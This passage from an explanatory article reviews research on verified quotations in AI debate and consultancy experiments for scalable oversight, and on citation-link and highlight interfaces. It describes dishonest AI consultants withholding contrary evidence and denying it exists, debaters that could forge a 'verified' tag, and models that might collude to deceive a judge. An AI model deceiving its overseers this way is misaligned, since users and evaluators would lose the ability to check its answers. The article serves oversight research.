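Missing sources also led models to flag correct citations as false. The test set contains 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the others through other searches and left 33 undecided. Verma's claim that database lookups largely solve the problem of invented cases holds only if the database is nearly complete. A string check that has to find its own sources therefore needs a third result, besides "found" and "not found", for quotations whose source it could not obtain.

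## Verified quotations in debate and consultancy experiments

A string check can show that a quotation is genuine, but the evaluator still has to decide whether the answer is right. Debate experiments measure how much genuine quotations help with that decision. In a typical set-up, two models read a story and argue for opposing answers to a question about it, before a judge who has not read the story. The judge sees their arguments and the passages they quote, and a program marks which quotations are genuine. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

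These experiments belong to research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The hidden story stands in for the knowledge the supervisor lacks. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same situation as a consultancy judge. The haulier is in this situation if the assistant has the bridge report and the haulier has not read it.

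### The hidden story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions from QuALITY, a collection of comprehension questions about long texts. Their texts were science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, which few judges would have read. They kept questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly but most readers with only 45 seconds got wrong. For each question they used the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

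A debate had three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, in at most 150 words each, so neither could respond to the other until the next round. A consultant could write 300 words per round, so judges read at most 900 words in either set-up. Consultants also had to answer questions between rounds. In the interactive version the human judge asked the questions, and in the static version a model asked them and the human judge only read the finished transcript. Debates also had an interactive version, but questioning the debaters did not make human judges more accurate.

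The debaters and consultants in the main experiments were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. To make them more persuasive, the researchers had them write 16 versions of each argument. A second model, which like the judge had not read the story, then chose the version most likely to convince a judge.

### How the program labels quotations

The debaters' instructions told them to put each quotation between tags named "quote". A program then removed punctuation and capital letters from the quotation and the story, and searched the story for the quoted words. There were three possible cases:

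| What the debater wrote | What the program did | What the judge should do |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged words that are in the story | changed the tags to "v_quote", for verified | trust that the words are in the story |
| Tagged words that are not in the story | changed the tags to "u_quote", for unverified | not trust them |
| Words in ordinary quotation marks, without tags | nothing | not trust them |

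Model judges saw the tags, while human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow. The rule for untagged words applies to quotations that the parser misses.

None of the three cases covers a debater that forges the "verified" tag, although the debaters' instructions described the tag and the debaters saw it in the transcript from the second round on.

Removing all punctuation is a loose form of normalisation. In the bridge report, "all traffic that finding is withdrawn" would pass as a single quotation, although it runs across two sentences. In a story, the speech marks matter most, because a debater could leave them out and present a character's lie as the narrator's own statement, and the program would still label the words as verified. The check also doesn't identify the speaker, and in one of the debates below the whole dispute depended on who was speaking.

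### Whether judges pay attention to the labels

Khan and colleagues found that, with their first instructions, a model judge believed unverified quotations just as readily as verified ones. They tested this by altering finished debates on 150 questions. In some copies they removed the labels or marked one debater's verified quotations as unverified, but left the wording alone. The judge's accuracy hardly changed, so the labels were having little effect.

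They then rewrote the instructions to explain the labels more explicitly and had the judge consider, before deciding, whether verified quotations supported each argument. With the new instructions, accuracy was high when the dishonest debater's quotations were labeled "unverified" and low when the honest debater's were, so the judge was now using the labels. Even so, the model judges sometimes gave weight to unverified quotations despite the instructions, and Khan and colleagues list this among the judges' biases.

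In the same test, when the honest debater's quotations had the wrong label, the judge tended to choose the wrong answer, although every quoted word was in the story. A strict check that rejects genuine quotations because of a curly quotation mark could therefore mislead a judge who follows the labels. This may justify somewhat looser normalisation, at least for quotations from prose.

The labels also influenced what debaters wrote. The program checked the 16 versions of each argument before the second model chose among them, so a version with a false quotation was at a disadvantage. For every model Khan and colleagues tested, debaters used more verified quotations on average when their arguments were selected this way or revised after criticism. Weaker debaters invented or repeated quotations more often.

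Human judges relied heavily on quotations too. Of the 16 who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they mostly relied on them when making decisions.

### Accuracy with and without help

Twenty-one paid human judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. To find out how well people could guess, Khan and colleagues also collected 480 judgments on 24 questions from judges who saw only the question and the two answers. The table gives the share of correct judgments.

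| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | about 89% | 92.5% |

The human figure in the last row comes from the QuALITY paper, which tested readers on a wider set of hard questions. Khan and colleagues expect people would do at least as well on the narrower set in their study. The model judges' 48% is no better than guessing, which suggests the models did not remember the stories from training.

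One can express the value of each set-up as the share of the gap it closes between a judge with no help and a judge with the whole story:

share of gap closed = (accuracy with help − accuracy without help) / (accuracy with the story − accuracy without help)

For model judges, debate closes 63% of the gap, (76 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), and consultancy closes 13%. Both set-ups used the same quotation program and word limit, so verified quotations alone help a model judge little when a single expert, who may be dishonest, chooses them.

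As *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues, unaided judges are a weak baseline because they have less information than judges who read a debate. Part of the gain from 60% to 88% may come just from reading some of the story. Comparing debate with consultancy is fairer, since consultancy judges also read extracts.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. Their explanation is that selecting for persuasion helps a debater more when it defends the right answer, but helps a consultant more when it defends the wrong one. If this pattern holds, consultancy becomes a worse check as models improve.

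The human judges also rated their confidence in each answer between 5% and 95%. In static debates, 65% of judgments had at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. Combining the votes of several judges on the same question raised accuracy in debate to between 95% and 98%. Either method would suit an evaluator who can send doubtful cases to someone with access to the source.

### Quotations without arguments

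The experts in these experiments both quoted and argued, so the results do not show which of the two helped. Khan and colleagues separated them by running three versions of the debates and consultancies, in which experts could give only quotations, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo was both the expert and the judge.

In both debate and consultancy, judges did best with quotations only and worst with arguments only. An expert that argues without quoting can invent events that support its answer, and the judge cannot check them. An expert limited to quotations can use only what is in the story, which gives the honest side an advantage. Adding arguments to the quotations made judges less accurate, because the arguments let the dishonest side explain the passages in its favor.

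Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments in their main experiments, since people find quotations more natural to read with explanations. They did not test the quotations-only version with human judges, who may need some explanation to follow extracts from a story they have never read. If people respond as the model did, an evaluator should read the quotation before the assistant's account of it. The haulier who first reads "That finding is withdrawn" would then be harder to persuade that the finding still stands.

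### What went wrong in 161 judgments

Human judges were wrong in 161 of 953 judgments, with error rates of 12% in debates and 22% in consultancies. Khan and colleagues read each transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story to find the causes. One wrong judgment could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Wrong judgments in debates | Wrong judgments in consultancies |
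|---|---|---|
| The honest expert chose its quotations poorly | 67% | 13% |
| The judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | does not apply | 74% |
| The honest debater did not answer its opponent adequately | 26% | does not apply |
| The right answer was hard to show through quotations | 26% | 5% |
| The judge misread the exchange or overlooked evidence | 25% | 11% |
| The judge believed a dishonest consultant without plausible evidence | does not apply | 14% |
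| The right answer needed large inferences from the text | 14% | 4% |
| The honest expert used unverified quotations | 0% | 3% |

Misquotation by the honest side hardly matters in this table. Genuine quotations were available in almost every case, and the problem was which ones the judge saw. In debates, the honest debater often did not quote a passage in the story that clearly proved the right answer or disproved the opponent's claim. In consultancies, the dishonest expert avoided such passages on purpose.

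Consultancy judges could ask for contrary evidence, but they learned little from a refusal. An honest consultant has none, and a dishonest one can claim the same, so a judge without the story cannot tell them apart.

### How an opponent exposes selective quotation

An opponent can quote passages that the other side leaves out. Suppose a debater or consultant says that the 20-tonne lorry may cross and quotes "the bridge is safe for all traffic" from the bridge report. The program correctly labels the quotation as verified. If the haulier asks the consultant whether the report says anything to the contrary, the consultant can say no, and no program checks that answer because it is in the consultant's own words. In a debate, the opponent has read the same report and is trying to win, so it can quote "That finding is withdrawn". The program verifies that quotation too, and the haulier can compare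 the two passages.

A simple model shows how much this can help. Suppose that each side can always find a genuine quotation that looks convincing on its own. A consultancy judge then learns nothing from seeing one, and is right 50% of the time. In a debate, suppose that the honest side finds a decisive counter-quotation with probability r, and that the judge guesses when it doesn't. The judge's accuracy is then

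r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2

An accuracy of 88% would correspond to r = 0.76. The real consultancy judges did much better than 50%, since dishonest consultants often lack a convincing passage, so the difference between debate and consultancy is too large in the model. But the model explains why judges in debates most often went wrong because the honest debater chose quotations poorly, which is the only cause of wrong judgments in the model.

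Khan and colleagues reproduce a debate in which one debater successfully countered a quotation with another. The question was what a girl called Teena does in the first two chapters of a story. Both answers said that she goes on a hike with her friend Eddie. The wrong one added that he teaches her about isotopes on the way, and its defender quoted a genuine passage in which Eddie explains how atomic scientists make things radioactive. The opponent replied that this conversation takes place later, at dinner, and quoted Teena's mother, who was not on the hike, asking "if you could explain what a radioisotope is, Eddie". In the last round, the wrong answer's defender no longer denied the dinner conversation and argued that Teena's learning went beyond it. The judge chose the right answer with 85% confidence.

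The opponent's failure to reply was part of the evidence in this case. The words "at dinner" were the honest debater's own and had no label, but the opponent would have had reason to correct them if they were false. In a debate, even a claim without a quotation gains some credibility if the other side does not dispute it.

### When counter-quotation fails

In a failed consultancy, the judge had to decide why nobody in a town knows a man called Haron Gorka. The right answer was that he is a visitor from another star system. The consultant argued that he was using a false name, and quoted townspeople who had never heard of him. All of this fitted both answers. The judge asked directly whether Gorka might be an interstellar visitor, and the consultant replied that the text did not support the idea. An opponent could have settled the question by quoting the story's line about "visiting every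 habitable star system from our home near Canopus". With no opponent, the judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

A judge's questions can expose a false answer that depends on an event missing from the story. In another consultancy, the consultant claimed that a character named Conners was angry because a senator had told him off. The judge asked for a passage showing that the senator had been in touch. The consultant quoted the same conversation again, then admitted that its claim was an inference, and the judge chose the right answer. Asking for a quotation is therefore a good way to test a specific claim, but a poor way to find evidence that the consultant is hiding.

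A debate can fail even when both sides quote accurately. In one story, two aliens disguised as people ask each other why they have come to Earth. One is looking for a source of meat, the other for places to send tourists who enjoy watching wars. The judge had to decide which of them was called Paul. Each debater quoted a different alien's reply and claimed that Paul had said it, and the program verified both quotations. The honest debater repeated its quotation in all three rounds, but the judge chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence.

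Sixteen words of the story would have shown that the narrator was not the one looking for meat. Just before the reply about meat, the narrator asks the question, followed by the words "I asked him". A quotation running from that question into the reply would have contradicted the dishonest debater's statement that the narrator had asked and Paul had answered with the line about tourists. The program would have accepted this longer quotation as it did the shorter one, but only the debaters could know that it was needed.

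Some answers are hard to prove with quotations. If the right answer depends on something that never happens in a story, no passage proves its absence, and the judge can only note that the opponent has not found a passage where it happens. Khan and colleagues' debaters wrote at the same time, so a quotation that first appears in the third and final round gets no reply. A judge should give it less weight than one that has held up against a reply.

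### Debates between people

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters. Of the 19 participants, 12 were on New York University's undergraduate debate team. The stories also came from QuALITY. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of them quoted from the story, and a consultant had twice as much. The interface marked genuine quotations in yellow, the colour that Khan and colleagues used for unverified ones. It also listed them in story order so the judge could see which came first.

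The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop. The score for a session was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Someone who gives each answer 50% and stops at once scores −1. A judge who is 95% sure scores about −0.07 when right and −4.3 when wrong, before the penalty for extra rounds, so a few confident mistakes outweigh many correct judgments.

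| Experts | Set-up | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average score | New quoted characters per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 | 362 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 | 402 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 | 127 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 | 169 |

With human experts, judges were more accurate in debate than in consultancy, and the difference was statistically significant but not overwhelmingly so (p = 0.04). The average consultancy judge was right 74% of the time but still scored worse than someone who stopped immediately and gave each answer a 50% chance. The penalty for extra rounds explains at most about 0.2 of the shortfall, and the rest comes from misplaced confidence. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident in an answer were right only 88% of the time.

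Consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did, but the extra verified text did not make up for the lack of an opponent. Judges saw an average of 3.5% of the story in human debates and 5.8% in consultancies. Michael and colleagues think consultants have to offer more evidence because their claims carry little weight on their own, whereas a debater can rely on the opponent's failure to refute a claim.

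The causes of error resemble those Khan and colleagues found later. In 52% of the wrong human consultancies, the judge failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant, and in 46% of the wrong debates, the honest debater left out important evidence. Each percentage is based on only about 25 wrong judgments. In a quarter of the wrong debates, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other's quotations. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the first and after any change of mind.

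Michael and colleagues describe earlier debates on QuALITY questions that had not helped judges significantly. Those debates lasted one or two turns, and the judges had 90 seconds to look through the story, so the extracts may have added little to what judges could find by skimming. In the later experiments with positive results, judges saw only the parts of the story that the experts chose to quote.

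Judges got no such benefit when GPT-4 debated. It quoted less than half as much new text as people did, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for human debaters. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right in 87% of consultancies in which it defended the wrong answer but only 74% of those in which it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time.

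Consultancy accuracy is also not an estimate of how often a user will be misled. If judges are right 60% of the time with dishonest human consultants and 74% overall, and half the consultants are dishonest, then the judges are right about 88% of the time with honest ones. With an assistant that is wrong in 10% of cases, the same judges would be right about 85% of the time (0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60%), whereas accepting every answer would make them right 90% of the time. In practice, people would probably trust a usually reliable assistant more than these judges trusted the consultants. The experiments measure how well judges tell right answers from wrong ones under the hardest conditions, when they have no reason to expect either.

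### Other texts, and judges who can read them

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks with 128 questions each, using models as both experts and judges. Three of the tasks, based on QuALITY, BoolQ and GPQA, hid an article from the judge. BoolQ's articles are short, and a judge may not need them. GPQA is a set of very difficult science questions, and in the version used here the article explains the answer. A tool checked whether the experts' quotations were in the article. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, wrote the arguments, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

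Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. On the tasks with a hidden article, they also did better with debate than without help, but not better than judges who could read the article. Reading the source is therefore the better check when it is available and short enough, at least for a model judge, and debate with verified quotations is useful when it is not.

On tasks without a hidden article, such as mathematics and logic, debate had little or no advantage over a judge who answered alone. Kenton and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments limited judges artificially by showing them only short verified quotations. Real supervisors may instead lack reasoning ability or knowledge, which quotations do not supply.

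Kenton and colleagues also let the expert choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how an assistant works. In consultancy, judges were then equally likely to accept the expert's answer whether it was right or wrong. In debate, where an opponent argued for the other answer, judges were much better at rejecting the expert's answer when it was wrong and slightly worse at accepting it when it was right.

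### Newer studies, and what the older models leave open

Some more recent experiments do not use hidden texts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. The debaters had no source document to quote from, so a program could not have checked their quotations against one. Five experiments with people had 507 participants in total. In the main debate experiment, 41.3% of human judges chose the right claim before the debate and 57.6% did after it, while consultancy brought no gain.

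The 57.6% is not directly comparable with Khan and colleagues' 88%. Carro and colleagues used real subjects and arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about them, while Khan and colleagues used obscure stories, whose plots nobody has prior beliefs about. The result still shows that debate can help people without verified quotations. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

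In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate again beat consultancy for both human and model judges. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates about disputed factual claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a way to produce training labels. The judge in that study sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, so a weaker judge's disadvantage is its lower skill.

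*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) used QuALITY and BoolQ in a set-up modelled on that of Kenton and colleagues. On QuALITY, judges with greater general ability did better, but more able debaters were no better at deceiving them. On BoolQ, neither the judge's nor the debaters' ability made much difference. The paper also points out that the debaters have to oppose each other, a condition every result in this section depends on, and that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge. If both debaters avoid the passage that decides the question, the judge is in the same position as someone questioning a dishonest consultant.

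The main experiments on verified quotations used models that are now old. Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 in 2023, Khan and colleagues ran their experiments between November 2023 and January 2024, and Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro and weaker models. This matters most for the results about how models quote, lie and judge, and least for the debates between people, which did not depend on any model's ability. The best current models copy short passages almost perfectly from clean text, so honest debaters should now produce fewer unverified quotations. Current models may also be better at finding the decisive passage, which would help debate, and at arguing for a wrong answer, which would make consultancy less reliable.

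Model judges ignored the labels until they received explicit instructions, and this finding also needs a new test before a developer relies on a current model as a judge. Khan and colleagues' method is easy to repeat. The developer takes finished transcripts, relabels one side's verified quotations as unverified and checks whether the judge's decisions change.

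## Links and highlights that show where a quotation comes from

Unlike the judges in the debate experiments, who could not open the story, most people who read an AI answer can open its source, but checking it takes time and effort. A good interface reduces the work of finding the quoted words, reading around them and switching between windows, though it cannot make a quotation genuine or an answer right.

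*LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much source text a reader has to read to check a single fact, using news summaries for which people had marked the evidence. On average, it is 128 characters if the interface shows only the relevant spans, 279 if it shows whole sentences, and 4,680 if it shows whole documents. At an ordinary reading speed of about 1,400 characters a minute, reading this takes from about five seconds to more than three minutes.

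Three aids reduce this work:

- A link takes the reader to a place in the source. If the haulier clicks on "It is not safe for lorries above 12 tonnes", the bridge report opens at character 29.
- A highlight marks words, either in the source or in the answer.
- Surrounding text shows what comes before and after the quoted words. Next to "the bridge is safe for all traffic", the haulier would see "The 2019 report said" and "That finding is withdrawn".

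If software found a quotation by exact search or copied it by reference, its position is known, and a link built from that position proves that the words appear there in the stored version of the document. If a model picked the passage, the link proves only that the passage exists. A highlight proves nothing; it only draws attention to some words and away from others. Surrounding text lets readers check whether anything nearby changes the meaning, but they will still miss a withdrawal of the claim ten pages later.

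### Phrase-level links in Traceable Text

The Traceable Text interface by Kambhamettu and colleagues shows a medical note and GPT-4's summary of it side by side, with links between them that were mostly correct. Each linked claim in the summary has a light blue background. When the reader points at a claim, the claim and its passage in the note both turn a deeper blue. This also works in reverse, so a patient who points at a technical phrase in the note sees the plain wording in the summary. Holding down a key marks every linked passage, which also shows the parts of the note that the summary leaves out.

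The links can expose errors because a claim with no basis in the note may have no link, or its link may lead to a passage that contradicts it. In one example, the summary's claim that the doctor had requested tests to monitor blood pressure linked to the words "Hypertension: Stable, continue current".

Kambhamettu and colleagues recruited 21 people, 16 of them from a patient and family advisory council, and 20 finished the study. Participants answered questions about medical notes, half the time with links and half without. Each question had five options, and an answer counted only if the participant ticked all the correct ones and no others, so a guess had about a 3% chance of being right. Four questions were about summaries with real GPT-4 errors, and to answer them participants had to notice that the summary and the note disagreed. They got 70% of these right with links and 12.5% without,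 and took 1.8 minutes per question with links instead of 2.9. On four more questions about summaries that doctors had checked, they got 90% right with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

The first result is based on only 40 answers per condition, but the gap between 28 correct answers with links and 5 without is large. Participants without links were about as confident as those with them, even though most of their answers were wrong, so a reader's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have spotted an error. The benefit is probably smaller in everyday use, where nobody asks the reader a question that depends on the disagreement.

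Three participants found links less useful when the summary and the note used almost the same words. Verbatim quotations always match their source, so showing readers the same words again adds little once software has checked them. The main benefit of opening the source is probably the surrounding text.

### Selecting any phrase in LAQuer

In Traceable Text, a model decides in advance which phrases get a link. In LAQuer, the reader selects any words in the answer, and the system then looks for their source. Suppose the assistant writes "The inspectors examined the east bearing. It needs replacing before lorries above 12 tonnes may cross", and the haulier selects "It needs replacing". The system works in two steps:

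1. A model rewrites the selected words so that they make sense on their own, here as "The east bearing needs replacing".
2. A model lists the spans of the source that support this statement, and a program locates them. If the wording does not match, the program looks for a close match and then asks the model again, up to five times. If that fails too, it falls back on the answer's original citation or, if there is none, on all the source documents.

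Hirsch and colleagues tested the method, without human readers, on news summaries and long answers to questions. GPT-4o split the texts into single facts, and a program matched each fact to the words a reader might select. Another model then judged whether the source text shown supported each fact, first as selected and then with its context restored. The table covers texts written without citations, and the word counts leave out common words such as "the".

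| Task | Text shown to the reader | Words | Supports the fact as selected | Supports it with context restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | all source documents | 1,682 | 82.2% | 84.5% |
| News summaries | spans found by LAQuer | 32 | 62.5% | 49.7% |
| Long answers | all source documents | 4,637 | 69.5% | 71.0% |
| Long answers | spans found by LAQuer | 38 | 65.1% | 65.4% |

The reader has about 50 to 120 times less to read, but the shorter text often leaves out part of the evidence. Hirsch and colleagues also judged 20 examples per setting by hand and found that, with context restored, LAQuer's spans supported only 39.0% of the facts in the news summaries, compared with 91.5% for the full documents. The spans often omitted the article's main subject. In one case they covered the "issues" in a confirmation hearing but not that the hearing was for the Supreme Court. An interface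 that opened the source at the span and showed the surrounding paragraph would probably fix many of these failures, since the missing words are often nearby.

Checking a selected phrase instead of a whole sentence also saves less reading than the paper suggests. Hirsch and colleagues put the saving at 54%, but their own span lengths, 128 characters for a fact and 231 for a sentence, give 45%. Each selection also requires new calls to a model, which takes time and costs money.

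### Unfolding a citation in steps

One supporting passage does not tell the reader whether other sources disagree. Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, built an interface that shows both sides and adds a little information with each click. It works on answers from OpenSciLM, a system that answers scientific questions from open-access papers. The reader goes through these steps:

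1. Clicking on a cited sentence splits it into separate claims, usually one to three.
2. Selecting a claim shows bars that count the passages for and against it. The passages come from all the papers the answer cites, not only those cited in that sentence.
3. Clicking on a bar lists the passages, with colours for supporting and contradicting ones.
4. Opening a passage shows the original PDF at the right place, with the passage highlighted and an explanation written by a model. Other passages from the same paper have a paler highlight.
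5. If a passage relies on another paper, the reader can unfold it to see passages from that paper.

GPT-5.1 extracted and classified the passages. Software placed the highlights by searching the PDFs for runs of matching words. This search failed when the model had not copied a passage verbatim or when a PDF contained only page images. The system is too slow for everyday use, and the researchers had to find some of the papers by hand.

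Fifteen students, mostly doctoral and medical, each spent ten minutes reviewing one claim with this interface and ten minutes reviewing another with the chatbot ChatDOC, loaded with the same papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory to reflect the evidence. A grader who did not know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average score of 4.00 with the new interface and 2.87 with the chatbot. Participants opened a median of 20 passages in their source papers with the new interface, compared with two papers with the chatbot. Eight participants wrote a claim that took account of both supporting and contradicting evidence, six of them with the new interface.

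Participants also remembered more of the evidence with the new interface (51.3% correct versus 17.3%), but the researchers had used that interface to choose the test items, which favoured it. The study tested all the steps together, so it is unclear which ones helped. The counts of supporting passages also call for some caution. The researchers had a doctoral student examine all 113 passages that participants might see, and only 36.4% of those labelled as a paper's own supporting evidence contained original data or results.

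### Pointing to the doubtful parts of a summary

A reader who cannot check every sentence of a long summary has to decide where to start. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that colours each sentence of a summary according to how well the sources support it. A model splits the sentence into claims, and a program collects source sentences that are similar in meaning to each claim or share enough words with it. A second model call then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence. A sentence with one supported claim and one contradicted claim is half green and half red.

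In one example, a summary contains two claims, that Hurricane Harvey intensified over unusually warm water and that it made landfall as a Category 5 storm. The first claim is green and the second is red. Selecting the second leads to two source sentences that describe Harvey as a Category 4 hurricane.

The system also shrinks source text that it considers irrelevant, which leaves less to read but can hide a qualification. The program measures shared wording as the percentage of the claim's words that occur in a source sentence. For the claim "the bridge is safe for all traffic", the third sentence of the bridge report scores 100%. The fourth sentence, "That finding is withdrawn", shares only the word "is" and scores 14% (one word in seven). Unless the comparison of meanings identifies the fourth sentence as relevant, the system would highlight the finding and shrink its withdrawal.

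The study does not show whether the colours help, because its eighteen participants had the same labels and highlights in every condition. They worked with collections of 60 news articles, and only the arrangement of the articles on the screen changed. Arranging them by their relation to the summary raised the average number of correct tasks from 6.33 to 8.61 out of ten and cut the time from 12.25 to 8.24 minutes. Most of the gain came from tasks such as identifying topics. The arrangement made no significant difference to finding unsupported claims, and there was only weak evidence of a difference in finding contradicted ones.

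### When highlights make wrong answers convincing

A highlight doesn't guarantee exact wording, as *HoT* (Highlighted Chain of Thought; Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) illustrates. Its method prompts a model to repeat the user's question with tags around the key facts, then to write its reasoning with matching tags wherever it uses those facts. Software turns the tags into colours, so a reader can see which part of the question each step relies on. These highlights link the answer to the question, not to a separate source document. The model chooses what to highlight and also rewrites the question, so a coloured fact may not have the user's wording.

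In the study, 63 students each judged whether ten answers were correct. The questions covered arithmetic and reading comprehension, and half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the answers with highlights, and the others saw the same answers without them. All students had at most two minutes per answer.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
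| Correct answers recognised as correct | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers recognised as wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

The highlights cut the time students took by about a quarter, but they made students more willing to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. The effect was larger for wrong answers, and students with highlights were little better than chance at spotting these. The evidence that highlights hurt accuracy on wrong answers is stronger than the evidence that they helped on correct ones. If the spreads in the paper are standard deviations across students and the two groups were about equal in size, the drop is about 2.6 standard errors and the gain only about 0.9.

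Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still raise overall accuracy, because models are right more often than wrong. By the figures in the table, this holds if more than about 75% of the answers are correct. If 900 out of 1,000 answers are correct, students with highlights would reject 140 correct answers instead of 191, but accept 45 wrong answers instead of 28. Highlights then help overall only if accepting a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, and for a haulier with a 20-tonne lorry it does far more.

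In the same example, students would be right 81.5% of the time with highlights and 78.2% without. As with the consultancy judges, accepting every answer unread would score higher, at 90%. But checking is meant to catch the 100 wrong answers, and highlights made students worse at that.

Traceable Text helped people find errors and HoT did not, probably because the links in Traceable Text lead to a passage that readers can compare with the claim. The errors in its summaries were contradictions or additions, which this comparison reveals. A highlight in HoT only reassures readers that the model used a number from the question. They had no reason to doubt that, and the calculation may still be wrong.

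### Whether people open citations

A link helps only if someone follows it, and there is little evidence that people do. In the *Attribution Gradients* study, participants with the chatbot overwhelmingly ignored the citations in the original answer and went straight to the chatbot to search the papers. Several used it instead of reading. One said that scrolling through its answers "funneled me into agreement". These participants were experienced readers of research papers whose only task was to review the evidence for one claim, so people with less time and no such instructions probably open fewer sources. Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues also cite earlier work by Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025), which reported that people engage less deeply with the sources of AI search engines than with those of ordinary search.

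*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 64 professionals, about 60% of whom said they used an external tool, such as a search engine, to check information that a language model had added to their documents. Only a minority reported no checking. But these were people's own accounts of their habits, and the respondents had volunteered on a messaging platform for office workers. A developer can get better evidence by logging how often users open a quotation's source and how long they stay there.

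If people rarely open links, that is not necessarily a problem. The haulier may not need to open the report if the interface shows the quoted sentence and the ones around it. It is more worrying if people open links no more often for wrong answers than for right ones, because then the links are not helping them find errors.

### Tools for raters

A reader has one answer and can choose which parts to check, so a tool for readers can wait for a click or a selection. Raters have to judge every answer in a batch, so their tool should go through every quotation and record a verdict on each.

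Laban and colleagues built InkSync, a text editor with separate tools for writers and for people who check the text later. When a model suggests a change that adds new information, the editor warns the writer and offers search queries for checking it. A separate screen lets an auditor trace all the model's text that remains in the finished document, and so catch errors the writer missed. In a user study, the checking step reduced the number of inaccurate edits that writers accepted by 44%, and the audit identified up to 73% of inaccurate edits. The editor relies on the model to flag new information, so a false statement that the model doesn't flag gets no warning.

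Raters who compare two answers need to see both in the same display. If one answer has more highlights, raters may prefer it for that reason, just as the students in HoT were more willing to accept highlighted answers. Training would then reward highlights whether or not the answers were better.

The reward model also has to receive the same text that raters see, as it did in GopherCite's training. Raters who see the surrounding text may reject the quotation "the bridge is safe for all traffic" because of the sentence that follows it. A reward model given only the quotation cannot learn that reason, and might instead learn to give low scores to short quotations or the word "safe".

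Speed matters to raters too, but a thorough check is slow. For Traceable Text, doctors typically needed 10 to 25 minutes to review a summary of about 150 words, a note of about 300 words and the links between them. A tool that gets raters through an answer in 47 seconds may have removed part of the check. Preliminary tests by Nguyen and colleagues also found no clear evidence that highlights make a model more accurate as a rater.

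### Design rules and objections

The simplest improvement is to show the sentence before and the sentence after each quotation, without requiring a click. In the bridge report, this would reveal both the 12-tonne limit and the withdrawal. It does give readers more text, when the purpose of quoting was to give them less. Here the text grows from 56 to 162 characters, which takes about five more seconds to read. A more serious problem is that no fixed number of sentences is always enough, because a contract may define a term 30 pages earlier. Readers therefore still need a link to the full document.

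An interface should also distinguish what software has verified from what a model has inferred. For example, an underline could show that the quoted words appear at a given position in the source, while a model's label, such as "supports", could be written out with the reason for it. Readers may overlook the difference, and explaining it takes up space. But without the distinction, readers who learn that the positions are always right may assume that the labels are too.

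A developer could mark the claims that have no source instead of colouring those that do. The HoT results suggest that colour makes text look reliable, and Traceable Text showed that a missing link can be a useful sign of an error. None of these studies tested marking unsourced claims. It might irritate readers, since ordinary sentences such as "Here is a summary" would also be marked unless the software recognised and skipped them.

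Opposing passages should be as easy to reach as supporting ones. Participants in the *Attribution Gradients* study used them, and one said that the chatbot had left them to think of questions from the other side. Readers may take an empty list of opposing passages as proof that none exist. The *Attribution Gradients* interface searches only the papers that the answer already cites, so if those papers are one-sided, the list will be too. The label should show where the software looked, for example "no opposing passage found in the four cited papers".

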